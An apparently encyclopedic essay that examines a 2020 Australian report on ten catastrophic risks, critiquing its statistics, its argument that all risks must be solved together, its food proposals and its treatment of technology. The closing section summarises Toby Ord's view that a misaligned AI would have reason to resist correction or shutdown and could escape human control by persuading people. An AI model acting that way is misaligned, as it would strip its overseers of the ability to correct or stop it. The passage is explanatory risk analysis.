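# Surviving and Thriving in the 21st Century: the Commission for the Human Future's 2020 roundtable and report

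## The roundtable and the ten risks it considered

*Surviving and Thriving in the 21st Century* is a 38-page report on threats to human civilisation. The Commission for the Human Future, a new Australian civil society body, published it on 22 April 2020. It summarises the Commission's first roundtable, an online meeting on 28 March that considered ten catastrophic risks, including climate change, nuclear war and chemical pollution. The report ends with a single recommendation, that the nations and peoples of the Earth come together to prepare a plan for humanity to survive and thrive.

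Pandemic disease was on the list, which was already about three years old when the Covid-19 virus appeared, and the report came out in the first months of the pandemic. John Hewson, the Commission's chair and a former leader of Australia's Liberal Party, said the pandemic shows "how vulnerable and unprepared we are" in a press release from the Australian National University (ANU), *Plan urgently needed to meet threats to human survival* (2020). Guardian Australia opened its story by saying that governments should use the urgency of the pandemic to take on all ten dangers. A university institute, ANU ICEDS, reposted that opening in *Ten threats to humanity's survival identified in Australian report calling for action* (2020).

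### From a book to a commission

The list of ten risks came from Julian Cribb, a Canberra science writer. His book *Surviving the 21st century* (2016) examined ten "intersecting areas of activity" that endanger civilisation and perhaps the species. (The book came out in September 2016 with a 2017 copyright date, and the Commission cites it as 2017.) Cribb belonged to ANU's Emeritus Faculty, which hosted a three-hour discussion of his arguments among 37 academics and students on 27 June 2017. Bob Douglas, a retired epidemiologist and a director of the think tank Australia21, chaired the meeting and edited the Faculty's report on it, *Pathways past the precipice* (2017). The report's first proposal was a university working group to develop the case for an "Australian Future Change Commission".

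The university's Vice-Chancellor appointed a working group headed by Hewson. Douglas's *Time for Australia to lead in building a safer future* describes the group's plan for a national body with an independent board, funded equally by government, business and the community. The same circle also ran a volunteer group called Humans for Survival, whose web address the Commission later used. The Commission launched at the end of 2019, according to Hunter and Hewson's *Our Survival As A Species Requires Urgent Action* (2021). Its first report ends with a form inviting supporters to subscribe at $50 a year, a more modest arrangement than the national body the group had planned.

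### How the editors put the report together

Most contributors wrote a page of key points before the meeting. The Commission then held three Zoom sessions, each lasting more than an hour and a half with at least 30 people present, and sent participants transcripts of the recordings. Five people who held positions in the Commission wrote the report from the transcripts and key points: Hewson, Douglas, Cribb, the cardiologist Arnagretta Hunter and the television producer Alison Leigh.

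The appendix lists 38 contributors with a wide range of expertise, including Will Steffen and Mark Howden on climate, Corey Bradshaw and Hugh Possingham on ecology and conservation, Terence Hull on demography, John Quiggin on economics, Raina MacIntyre on infectious disease and Toby Walsh on artificial intelligence. Tilman Ruff and Sue Wareham came from the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, and Paul Barratt had run the federal Department of Defence. About a third of the contributors had worked in medicine or health research, and two were students. The group started from less varied views, as thirteen of the 38 sat on the Commission's board or held one of its offices, and four (Douglas, Stafford Smith, Ian Dunlop and Jenny Goldie) had praised Cribb's *Surviving the 21st Century* on its publisher's page.

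Members have since given different accounts of how many people took part and when they met. Douglas, in *Surviving the mega-threats to our world*, counted 37 participants, while the members who introduced the report in The Conversation wrote of "more than 40". The 38 names include anyone who spoke or sent in key points, so a difference of one or two is easy to explain, but the higher figure is harder to explain. Hunter and Hewson later placed the meeting in February 2020, which must be a mistake, because the Commission's communiqué about "our online Roundtable today" is dated 28 March. Carbon News reported on the communiqué on 1 April in *Australian academics call for survival strategy* (2020).

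### Ten risks, chosen beforehand

Set beside Cribb's ten areas, the Commission's list is plainly the same one.

| Cribb's book | The Commission's report |
|---|---|
| Mass extinction | Collapse of ecosystems and mass extinction of species |
| Resource depletion | Decline of key natural resources, especially water |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction |
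| Climate change | Global warming, sea level rise and a changing climate |
| Universal toxicity | Universal pollution by chemicals |
| Food crises | Rising food insecurity and failing nutritional quality |
| Population and urban expansion | Population growth and demand beyond the Earth's carrying capacity |
| Pandemic disease | Pandemics of new and untreatable disease |
| Dangerous new technologies | Powerful, uncontrolled new technologies |
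| Self-delusion | National and global failure to understand and act preventively |

The 2020 list omits urban expansion and replaces "self-delusion" with a more diplomatic failure to understand and act. The other changes are only in wording. The 2017 meeting had already printed the same ten risks, and a footnote in the 2020 report refers readers to Cribb's book for a detailed description of them. So although the editors write "we identify these risks as", the 38 experts at the roundtable started from an existing list.

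Another group could easily have chosen different risks. The Global Challenges Foundation, which has issued such reports for some years, included chapters on asteroid impact and supervolcanic eruption in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021), but none on overpopulation or chemical pollution. Hunter and Hewson explain that the Commission deliberately concentrates on risks that people can reduce by changing their behaviour, which rules out asteroids and volcanoes. That focus doesn't explain why the Commission lists overpopulation and chemical pollution and the Foundation doesn't.

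The report shows that a few dozen well-qualified Australians were willing to lend their names to a call for action on these ten risks. Their standing gives that some weight, but the report is weaker evidence about the risks themselves. If the first session dealt with the threats, as the report's three-part layout suggests, each threat had about ten minutes. Nobody estimated a probability for any of them. The editors record no disagreement, though an economist, a demographer and an officer of Sustainable Population Australia are unlikely to have agreed on everything about population. The editors also don't state whether all 38 contributors approved the final text. A reader without the transcripts can't tell which sentences had wide support and which came from one person's page of notes.

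The ten risks are not officially ranked. Commission members writing in The Conversation presented them as "not prioritised over one another", but the report sometimes ranks them. It calls nuclear weapons "the greatest immediate threat to human health and welfare" on one page, and nuclear weapons and climate change together "the two greatest threats" on another. The trade site RenewEconomy took climate change to be the chief risk, which is a fair reading of some pages but not of others.

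### Catastrophic or existential?

A footnote defines a catastrophic risk as one that "menaces human civilization in general" and an existential risk as one that could wipe out the human species. Every existential risk is therefore also catastrophic, but a disaster that brought down states, trade and cities everywhere and still left survivors would be only catastrophic.

Nuclear war clearly fits both definitions. The editors write that it could wreck civilisation or even eliminate humanity, and they treat these as outcomes of different severity. A reader can understand this claim while doubting that extinction is likely.

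Chemical pollution is a harder case. The editors assert that it "poses a risk to human existence" because long exposure to small amounts of some chemicals contributes to cancers and to autoimmune, developmental, reproductive and neurological disease. They also give an estimate of nine million premature deaths a year, which is an enormous harm. But on the report's own figures (7.77 billion people, growing at 1.05% a year), the world was adding about 82 million people annually even after those deaths. For pollution to cause extinction, or even the fall of civilisation, something further would have to happen, such as a collapse in human fertility. The mention of reproductive disease may hint at this, but the editors never spell it out.

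*Surviving and Thriving in the 21st Century* doesn't consistently distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones. It calls the same ten items "catastrophic risks" in the opening pages, then "the ten existential threats" or "ten existential risks to humanity" in several later passages. Yet its section on nuclear weapons describes them and climate change as "not only catastrophic risks but direct threats to human existence", which suggests that the other eight are not direct threats of this kind. The tenth item, a failure to understand and act, fits the label "existential" even less well, because it can't kill anyone by itself but makes the other nine more likely or more severe. Hunter and Hewson were more precise a year later, when they wrote that all the risks have catastrophic potential and that "some" are potentially existential.

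Douglas had used a wider definition of existential risk in 2017. In Pearls and Irritations, an Australian public policy journal, he applied the term to events that could cause extinction or "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". Under this definition, climate change or the loss of ecosystems could count as existential if it caused a collapse from which humanity never recovered, even if some people survived. The damage has to be permanent, which the 2020 definition of catastrophe does not require. A collapse followed by recovery three centuries later would therefore be catastrophic in the Commission's sense but not existential under either definition. The wider definition would have suited much of the report's argument better, though the report would still have needed to show how chemical pollution could cause permanent collapse.

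### Four of the report's figures

The report gives many numbers but almost no references. Of its three footnotes, one gives the definitions and the other two cite books by Cribb. Some of the numbers are well supported. For example, the report claims that humanity uses 1.75 times what the Earth can regenerate each year, and *Underestimating the Challenges of Avoiding a Ghastly Future* (Bradshaw, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar figure of 170% for 2016. Four other numbers are less well supported, and each leans towards alarm.

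The claim that "since 1970, 60% of all land animals have disappeared" is probably a misreading of the Living Planet Index, which the conservation organisation WWF publishes. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2018* gave an overall decline of 60% in vertebrate population sizes between 1970 and 2014. The index includes fish and leaves out insects, so "all land animals" is wrong. It also averages rates of change, as WWF's *Media Summary* (2018) made clear, and the research platform TABLE warned at the time that a 60% decline did not mean 60% fewer animals.

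An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a wetland has 1,000 geese and 10 frogs, and the geese fall to 900 and the frogs to 1. The geese stand at 0.9 of their old number and the frogs at 0.1. The index uses a geometric mean, which here is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.3. That is an average decline of 70%, in a wetland that has lost 109 of its 1,010 animals, or about 11%. (The real index also gives different populations different weights.)

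The newest edition, WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), puts the average decline at 73% between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that half of the 35,803 populations in the data were declining, 43% were growing and 7% were stable. She also cautions against reading a higher figure in a new edition as a new loss, because researchers keep adding populations, which shifts the whole trend line. Since only half of the populations were declining, an average decline of 73% means that many of them fell very steeply.

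The mistake may have arisen when editors condensed notes from Bradshaw, who contributed to the roundtable. Bradshaw and colleagues list nearly the same facts as the report in nearly the same order, so his notes may well be the source of both passages: vegetation halved, a fifth of biodiversity gone, 70% of land altered, some 700 animal and 600 plant extinctions, and a million species at risk. Their paper correctly gives the wildlife figure as an average decline of 68% in vertebrate populations "that have been monitored across years". It also puts wild *mammals* at under a quarter of their former biomass, whereas the report refers to wild *animals*.

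The editors call 3°C of warming by 2050 "likely" under the policies of 2020. They put warming at that time at 1°C, so the claim requires another 2°C in thirty years, or about two-thirds of a degree per decade. Bradshaw and colleagues, who do not play down the danger, cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for warming of 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Even the early end of that range implies only about half a degree per decade, and the late end less than 0.2°C. In 2021 the Australian Academy of Science expected 3°C or more by 2100 if governments kept their existing pledges under the Paris Agreement. The two forecasts are not quite comparable, because policies can fall short of pledges, but they are fifty years apart. Three degrees by 2050 was a worst case worth planning for, but the editors were wrong to call it likely.

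The report warns of an "abrupt ice age" from less than 1% of nuclear weapons. It counts 13,890 weapons, so 1% is about 139. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, a 2007 study by Alan Robock and colleagues, models a similar number, with India and Pakistan exploding 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. Smoke from the fires rises into the stratosphere and dims the sun, and the world cools by about 1.25°C on average for several years. Such abrupt cooling could ruin harvests far from the war, so the editors' warning of famine has a basis, though other modellers dispute how much smoke would rise so high. The claim of an ice age has no basis, because the last ice age was roughly 6°C cooler than the pre-industrial climate at its coldest and lasted for tens of thousands of years. The effects would also depend much more on which weapons burn which cities than on the percentage used.

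The editors write that the population will exceed 15 billion by 2090 "without a decline in growth to 0 and below". Their arithmetic is correct. At 1% a year, a population doubles in about 70 years, so 7.77 billion people in 2020 would become 15.6 billion in 2090. At 1.05%, which the editors give as the actual rate, the total would be 16.1 billion. But the condition is wrong, because growth needn't fall to zero to keep the population under 15 billion. If the rate slid from 1.05% to 0.5% over the seventy years, the population in 2090 would be about 13.4 billion.

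The next paragraph of the report acknowledges that growth has been slowing and quotes the United Nations' medium projection of 10.9 billion for 2100, which works out at an average of about 0.4% a year. Bradshaw and colleagues mention more recent estimates in which the population peaks towards the end of the century. The figure of 15 billion therefore depends on the slowdown stopping. The report is also inconsistent about past growth. Its section on resources correctly says that human numbers have "tripled" since the middle of the twentieth century, but its section on population gives a "fourfold increase" over the same period.

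## Why the report says the risks must be solved together, and what it proposes

The report's main argument doesn't depend on any of these figures. The editors reason roughly as follows:

1. The ten risks share root causes.
2. They also affect one another.
3. A remedy for one risk can make another worse.
4. Humanity must therefore solve all ten together, at the same time, and in ways that make none of them worse.

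The premises are at least partly true, but the conclusion is much stronger than they can support.

### Shared causes and side effects

The editors trace the risks to population growth and overconsumption, an economic system that rewards GDP growth regardless of the damage, politicians who can't plan for future generations, and military and economic rivalry between states. These causes explain the environmental risks well, because more people who each consume more will use more water, clear more land and burn more fuel. IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, likewise lists waste, overconsumption and population growth among the pressures behind the decline of nature in *Tackle Together Five Interlinked Global Crises* (2024).

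Population growth combined with overconsumption, which the editors call the underlying driver of all the risks, explains nuclear weapons less well than other risks. Between 1986 and 2020, the world's population grew from about 5 billion to 7.8 billion while its stock of nuclear weapons fell from about 70,000 to under 14,000. Rivalry between states better explains both the build-up and the decline. In *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (2023), Rumtin Sepasspour, a member of the Commission's board, gave geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement as examples of common drivers. These fit nuclear weapons better than population growth does.

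The risks interact. Commission members writing in The Conversation noted that the response to Covid-19 had cut carbon pollution but also increased discussion of facial recognition and other uses of data. Tackling one problem can also make others worse. IPBES found that policies that prioritize food production improve nutrition but harm biodiversity, water and the climate, while focusing only on climate change can take land from food and wildlife. IPBES also describes a project in rural Senegal that tackled several problems at once. People there kept catching bilharzia, a parasitic disease, after treatment. The project reduced water pollution and removed the water plants that shelter the parasite's host snails. Infections in children fell by 32%, and villagers gained better access to fresh water.

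None of this shows that everything must happen at once. If action on one risk affects another, planners need to check for side effects, but they can do that one measure at a time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and left most other problems to other treaties. It also slowed global warming, because those chemicals trap heat. Some of their replacements trap heat too, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down. IPBES itself recommends carrying out measures "together or in sequence".

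The case for starting early on each risk is stronger. IPBES estimates that delaying action on climate change adds $500 billion or more a year in costs. But measures started at the same time can take effect at very different speeds. Lower birth rates take decades to reduce a population, because the large generations already born will have children of their own, while a government could take its nuclear missiles off high alert much sooner.

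The editors consider nuclear weapons and climate change more urgent than the rest of the ten risks. They warn that without an emergency response to climate change, civilisation will collapse, "rendering our ability to address other critical issues academic". If they are right, climate change should be addressed before most of the other risks.

### Can a remedy make nothing worse?

Read literally, the condition that solutions make no risk worse forbids every trade-off between risks, even a good one. Nuclear power, which the editors never discuss, is a hard case. Reactors emit no greenhouse gases while they run, and supply about 9% of the world's electricity. Ekberg reports in *Why Nuclear Energy Is Making a Global Comeback* that more than twenty countries pledged in 2023 to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. But a civilian programme can also give a country the materials, facilities and expertise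 for a bomb. In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that has weaker safeguards than earlier American agreements, but it has not yet taken effect.

Researchers disagree about how much nuclear power spreads weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* analyses more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and concludes that countries receiving nuclear help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed. Nicholas Miller's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Belfer Center, 2017) is more reassuring. Of the more than fifteen countries that had sought the bomb since the mid-1950s, only five had an energy programme under way first. Miller accepts that such programmes add technical ability, but argues that they also attract attention from foreign intelligence agencies and leave a country vulnerable if suppliers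 cut off its fuel. This protection depends on suppliers enforcing conditions, and Miller warned that American influence over the nuclear trade was shrinking. In George Washington University's *National Security Risks Grow with New Nuclear Energy* (2024), Sharon Squassoni expects the risks to increase as more countries build reactors.

If a reactor adds a small but real nuclear risk, the rule taken literally would forbid it even if it replaced several coal plants. The editors could reply that countries should build wind and solar power instead, which is a good answer in many places. Elsewhere, somebody has to compare a lower climate risk with a higher nuclear one.

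One way to do this, proposed in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018), is to rate each action by how much it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe, divided by its cost. Choosing actions within a budget is then what mathematicians call a knapsack problem, like deciding what to pack when not everything fits.

An invented example shows how the literal rule can lead to a smaller reduction in total risk. A government has $10 billion to spend. Solar power and storage would use all of it and lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 5 in a million. Reactors would cost $6 billion and lower the climate risk by 4 in a million, but raise the nuclear risk by 1 in a million. A vaccine stockpile would cost $4 billion and lower the pandemic risk by 3 in a million. The best choice is to buy both the reactors and the vaccines, which fit the budget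 and lower the total risk by 6 in a million. The literal rule excludes the reactors because they raise the nuclear risk, so the best remaining choice is solar power and storage, which lowers the total by 5 in a million.

A comparison like this needs probabilities, and the Commission didn't estimate any. Baum and Barrett note that the relative size of two risks matters less when one action reduces both. The Commission's list is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing measures that reduce several risks, but not for deciding trade-offs between them.

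The editors use softer wording in Part 3, where they write that a solution should, "if possible, reduce the level of risk all round". Lowering overall risk is a sensible aim, and it would allow the reactors and vaccines. But in the same sentence the editors still say that a solution must not make any other risk worse, and "if possible" doesn't apply to that part. The rule would work better if it applied to whole plans instead of single measures. A plan that paired reactors with stricter inspections might leave neither risk higher, and this may be what the editors mean by solving the risks "as a system".

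As a later chair of the Commission, Hunter took a more moderate position in *Toward our Human Future*, one that is much easier to defend. She argued that each risk deserves investment in its own right, but that countries should not address climate change in ways that raise the risk of nuclear war or dangerous AI.

### A food system to help with almost everything

The report's best example of a remedy with wide benefits is a "renewable global food system", which would combine regenerative farming (which rebuilds soil and uses few chemicals), food production in cities and deep-ocean aquaculture. The editors expect it to feed everyone, recycle all nutrients, store carbon in the soil, free up to 25 million square kilometres for wildlife and remove a major cause of war. If it worked, it would ease at least six of the ten risks.

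The details come from Cribb's book *Food or War*. In a summary of the book, Cribb (2019) explained that the land for rewilding is about half of what people now farm or graze. In *How food can end wars, repair climate and restore the Earth*, Cribb (2022) wrote that regenerative farms, cities and the sea would each supply roughly a third of the world's food.

Those shares look far out of reach. The report puts world food production at about 5 billion tonnes a year, so a third is about 1.7 billion. Eos' *Expanding urban agriculture could improve food security* estimates that farming all available vacant land, rooftops and building façades in cities could produce 100–180 million tons, or about a tenth of the urban share at best. FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026) reports that aquaculture produced a record of just over 100 million tonnes of fish and other aquatic animals in 2024. Tonnes are a crude measure,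 because a tonne of fish is more nourishing than a tonne of melons. Cribb's urban share also includes hydroponics and cultured cells, which don't need vacant lots. Both points narrow the gap, but it remains very large.

Farmers can give up half their land for rewilding only if cities and the sea supply two-thirds of the world's food. IPBES makes a more modest claim, that sustainable farming, less waste and healthier diets would let the current agricultural area meet future needs. This would greatly benefit wildlife by relieving the pressure to clear more land, but it wouldn't free 25 million square kilometres. Reducing waste may be the most useful part. The editors say that people waste up to 2 billion tonnes of food a year, so halving it could save up to 1 billion tonnes, over five times the highest estimate for urban farming.

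Cribb would pay for the change with a fifth of the world's military spending, a share he puts at $340 billion a year. In an article for his publisher, Cambridge University Press (2020), he called for a billion indigenous people and former farmers to manage the transition. If all the money went to them, each would receive $340 a year, and nothing would be left for the new farms.

The claim about war is also too strong. The editors write that two-thirds of the wars of the last century began in disputes over food, land and water, and that feeding everyone would help to prevent most wars. But a state may want its neighbour's land even if its own people are well fed. An article about Cribb's book, *Food Will Decide the Human Future*, describes famine as part of most major recent conflicts "as cause, effect or both". Where war causes the famine, a better food system won't prevent the war. It could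 still prevent some unrest, for instance when bread prices jump.

### Reforms before solutions

Changes on this scale need public consent. Part 2 of the report therefore sets out political and social reforms that the editors call "indispensable" to the solutions, though not solutions in themselves.

The editors want a more participatory democracy, in which ordinary people hear a range of expert views and then deliberate. They want women, young people, First Peoples, minorities and the poor to have a larger say, partly because they regard catastrophic risks as substantially a product of Western thought and practice. The proposal is attractive, but the editors seem to assume they already know what the public will decide. They hope for "greater cohesion and unanimity", and they write that the world must consider limiting birth rates "whether people or governments want to or not". A citizens'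 assembly in a coal-mining region might well choose to keep its mines open longer than the Commission would like, and the report doesn't say what should happen then.

Another reform is to replace the security of the state with human security, meaning the safety and wellbeing of people. The United Nations Development Programme had popularised the idea in 1994, but the pandemic made it easy to grasp, because a strong army couldn't make up for a shortage of hospital beds. The editors add "natural security", the protection of the ecosystems on which people depend. They tend to present military defence as the opposite of human security, which goes too far, because people under invasion aren't safe. The concept is more useful as a way of comparing dangers, so that defence spending has to compete with spending on disease or drought.

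The editors also want governments to count the cost of inaction. They argue that governments have treated preventing climate change as too expensive while largely ignoring the damage to later generations. IPBES estimates that current economic decisions leave out $10–25 trillion a year in costs to nature, health and the climate.

The editors propose education for survival in every subject and at every level, starting in preschool. They say this needs no major overhaul of the curriculum, which is hard to believe. They also propose a new science of human survival and wellbeing, which would get priority for research funding. To counter misinformation, they recommend that scientists leave party politics out when explaining risks, and describe how the risks affect particular neighbourhoods and what residents can do. That advice is sensible, though opponents could easily attack the exaggerated figures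 elsewhere in the report.

It is doubtful that these reforms are indispensable. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge accept that some political systems may need structural reform, but they write that public administrations "do not have to wait" for it. The editors partly agree, calling for cheap steps that governments can take immediately, but they don't identify which of their proposals meet that description.

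### The measures

Part 3 addresses the risks themselves, although it has no section on pandemics or technology. Parts 2 and 3 together propose actions for almost everyone.

| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Governments | Halve CO2 emissions by 2030, allow no new fossil fuel projects and phase out existing ones by 2040; join the treaty banning nuclear weapons; assess all hazards; carry out the Sustainable Development Goals; protect wildlife by law |
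| Businesses | Stop investing in fossil fuels; adopt zero waste and safer chemistry; answer for environmental damage |
| Universities | Offer degrees in surviving and thriving, and optional units in subjects such as law and medicine |
| Households | Change what they eat and buy; learn which products are unsafe; choose to have fewer children; press governments to act |

The most specific target is to halve emissions in the ten years from 2020. That means cutting them by 6.7% every year, which is more than the 2020 lockdowns cut global emissions (about 5%). The editors call the target achievable "both economically and technically", but they cite no study and give no base year.

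The editors want every country to ratify the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty then had 36 of the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, and all nine nuclear-armed states opposed it. The editors put their hope in pressure from informed citizens. They also want legislatures, not party leaders, to hold the power to start wars. Australians for War Powers Reform campaigned for this change, and its president, Paul Barratt, and secretary, Sue Wareham, both contributed to the roundtable.

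All-hazard risk assessment is probably the most practical proposal. A government reviews every serious danger to the country together, judges how likely and how harmful each is, and sets priorities accordingly. The editors say Britain, the United States and New Zealand already do this, but complain that such reviews often favour national security over human security. They want every country to include the ten risks in its assessment.

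By 2025, New Zealand had a different problem. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticised a government draft for concentrating on familiar local natural hazards and leaving out global catastrophes such as nuclear war. The United States has gone further, with a 2022 law that requires a joint assessment of several global threats. The study by RAND (2024) includes nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes among them. Such assessments could supply the probabilities that the Commission's argument lacks. They would also rank the risks, except perhaps the tenth, which isn't a separate hazard.

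The editors want to lower birth rates by voluntary means: education, healthcare, family planning, equality for women and better economic conditions. The world average had already fallen from 5 children per woman in 1965 to 2.4. The Sustainable Development Goals, which 193 countries adopted in 2015, promote most of the same conditions. But the goals also include GDP growth of at least 7% a year in the least developed countries, and the editors count the pursuit of GDP growth among the root causes of the crisis. One can defend growth in poor countries because it reduces poverty and tends to lower birth rates, but it also raises consumption, and the rule, taken literally, forbids that trade-off.

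The editors want new and existing chemicals tested thoroughly and dangerous ones withdrawn. They also suggest testing mixtures, since people rarely encounter one chemical at a time. They count 145,000 chemicals in production, which can form about 10.5 billion pairs, so regulators would have to choose which mixtures matter most.

### One recommendation

Although the report proposes these measures, its only formal recommendation is its call for nations and peoples to prepare a plan. It doesn't name anyone to convene them. The editors give no cost estimates for the measures and don't explain which should come first, and few of the measures have a deadline or a responsible body.

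Surviving and Thriving in the 21st Century aims to show that solutions exist. It acknowledges that they "fall short of all that is needed" and promises further roundtables on each risk. This is a fair reply to criticism that the proposals lack detail, and the series did continue. The Commission's report on food came out in June 2020, according to the livestock research institute ILRI. The Canberra Times discussed it under a headline asking whether Australia should appoint a minister for food, a proposal that a particular government could accept or reject.

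The reply works less well for the recommendation itself, because a call for a plan needs some account of who would make it. Rhodes and Kemp's *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* finds clusters of international regulation, often of questionable effectiveness, for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics, but mostly gaps for AI and many kinds of ecological collapse. A plan could strengthen the existing treaties and fill the gaps, or create a new body above them all, but the editors choose neither. They write that nations are powerless to reduce the risks unless they work together "in harmony", which comes close to giving every government a veto. If countries dealt with the risks separately, those willing to cut emissions could go ahead without waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm.

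## What the report says about technology and artificial intelligence

Part 3 of the report does not cover technology, so most of what the editors say about it is in a six-paragraph chapter of Part 1. Only three of those paragraphs discuss it. The other three complain of fragmented leadership and call for more public discussion, points that would fit almost anywhere in the report.

### From plastics to killer robots

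The chapter covers chemical pollutants, radioactive nuclides, plastics, AI, "robot killing machines", biotechnology, nanotechnology and electromagnetic radiation. This category is too broad to be very useful, and chemicals and nuclear weapons are already listed separately among the ten risks. The editors call electromagnetic radiation "entirely new to the Earth System", though sunlight is a form of it. They presumably mean radio waves from phones and transmitters, but they don't explain how these could threaten civilisation.

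AI is the only newer technology that the editors discuss at any length. They give biotechnology a single word, a surprising gap in a report from the first months of a pandemic, especially as one contributor, Raina MacIntyre, works on preventing bioterrorism. The separate chapter on pandemics attributes new diseases to causes such as deforestation, the wildlife trade and crowded cities, and doesn't mention engineered viruses or laboratory accidents.

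### Uncontrolled, uncontrollable or unregulated?

The list of risks in Part 1 includes "powerful, uncontrolled new technologies". The Summary repeats the list but uses "uncontrollable" instead. Appendix 4, which sets out the Commission's goals, refers to "unregulated expansion of disruptive technologies and artificial intelligence", and the media release, in Scimex's *Ten threats to human survival*, refers to "unregulated artificial intelligence". The editors use "uncontrolled", "uncontrollable" and "unregulated" interchangeably, but each would require a different policy.

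A technology is merely uncontrolled if somebody could control it but nobody does. The remedy is to make someone responsible for testing it, monitoring it and withdrawing it if it does harm.

An uncontrollable technology is one that nobody could manage even with plenty of money and goodwill. Inspectors could do little after its release, so the safest policy is not to build it, or at least to wait until someone learns how to control it. A gene drive might be an example. It is an engineered gene that spreads through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit it, so nobody could recall mosquitoes carrying one once they were breeding.

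Governments can respond to the unregulated expansion of technology with licences, limits on use or a slower rollout. But regulation doesn't guarantee control, since a virus can still escape from a licensed laboratory.

None of the three terms fits one of the editors' main complaints, that facial recognition, data mining and AI are tools to spy on people and control them. A police state has firm control of its cameras, and its laws probably authorise them, so giving the government more control over the technology could make things worse. People there need privacy laws and independent courts to protect them from whoever controls it.

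The editors probably had uncontrolled, rather than uncontrollable, technology in mind most of the time. They write that all these technologies could make other risks worse "if misused", which assumes that a person is misusing them. "Uncontrollable" may be a drafting error, but it is also the closest the report comes to the fear that advanced AI could escape human control, which the editors never develop.

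### How AI could make other risks worse

The editors treat AI as a contributor to other risks. They write that fake news distorts discussion of the climate, that machine learning helps manipulate elections and increase resource consumption, and that big technology companies widen inequality. The chapter on nuclear weapons adds that the nuclear-armed states are acquiring new weapons and capabilities, "such as AI, which lower the threshold for their use".

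This approach suits a report about connected risks. It also explains why the report includes inequality and the loss of privacy, though neither problem would destroy civilisation by itself. Surveillance, for example, could help a government silence people who object to its climate or weapons policy. The editors leave out such intermediate steps, so readers have to work out how each harm leads to a catastrophe.

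The editors also give no examples. The best-known election case at the time was Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and sold targeted political advertising. This was a serious breach of privacy, but there is little evidence that it changed an election result. False claims about the climate are much older than machine learning, although recommendation algorithms can spread them further. The editors are wrong to include quantum computing among the tools of surveillance, because no quantum computer in 2020 was powerful enough to be useful to a spy agency.

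The report's most important claim about AI is that it could increase the danger of nuclear war. AI could misread radar data or leave leaders less time to decide, and a convincing fake video could inflame a crisis. AI that could locate hidden submarines might tempt one country to strike first, or make another fear that it would. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Automation could have removed that judgement, but a better warning system might not have raised the alarm at all. AI can therefore make nuclear war less likely as well as more likely, depending on how governments use it, but Surviving and Thriving in the 21st Century mentions only the danger.

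### Conversations instead of measures

The editors say that none of these technologies has adequate oversight or regulation in the public interest. They recommend community pressure, participatory democracy and "kitchen-table conversations". Part 3 contains proposals for better chemical testing and for all-hazard assessments, which would include technology as one of the ten risks. It has no measure for AI, autonomous weapons or biotechnology.

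Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who contributed to the roundtable, had helped to organise open letters against autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2017. The editors supported a treaty banning nuclear weapons and could easily have asked for one on "robot killing machines" too. Governments could also copy San Francisco, which banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019.

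Public discussion is a good way to decide whether the police should use facial recognition, because the answer depends largely on what people value. It is much less useful for finding out whether an AI system will behave safely, which requires testing by people with technical skill. Someone also needs the legal authority to stop the system.

### Walsh and Ord in 2020

Walsh was the only AI specialist among the 38 contributors. In a Scimex comment dated 21 April 2020, Walsh welcomed the report and agreed that the danger was not "some Terminator like super-intelligence". It was "much more mundane and nearer": the erosion of human rights, the loss of privacy, the corruption of political discourse and widening inequality.

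These harms closely match those in the technology chapter, so Walsh's notes may have been one of its sources. The report never discusses whether a superintelligence could be dangerous, though Walsh's comment implies that the report rejects the idea. He may have been remembering the discussion at the roundtable, or he may have taken the editors' silence for agreement.

Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, took a very different view in *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, the month of the roundtable. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He estimated the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, at one in ten, higher than any other risk. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were about one in a thousand each. The editors should have known this line of research, because their list of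 resources begins with the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked.

Ord's argument is roughly that many researchers expect AI to surpass human abilities this century, but nobody knows how to make sure such a system has the right goals. In his view, a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, because either would stop it from achieving those goals. If it were also more capable than people, it might succeed.

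Ord's estimate of one in ten combines about a 50% chance that humanity builds such AI within the century with about a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Both numbers are personal judgements. Someone who preferred 20% and 5% would get one in a hundred, which is a tenth of Ord's figure but still ten times his estimate for nuclear war. AI could therefore still rank above nuclear war and climate change even if his estimate for AI were much too high, although his estimates for those two risks are judgements too.

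Ord's estimates cover only existential risks, in the wider sense that Douglas used in 2017, so they exclude a nuclear war from which civilisation later recovered. They are therefore consistent with the editors' view that nuclear weapons are the greatest immediate threat.

Ord's argument about the danger of AI doesn't depend on robots like those in "Terminator". The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI* summarises his point that the most destructive people in history stood out for their ability to convince others, not for their physical strength. An AI system could spread its messages through the internet.

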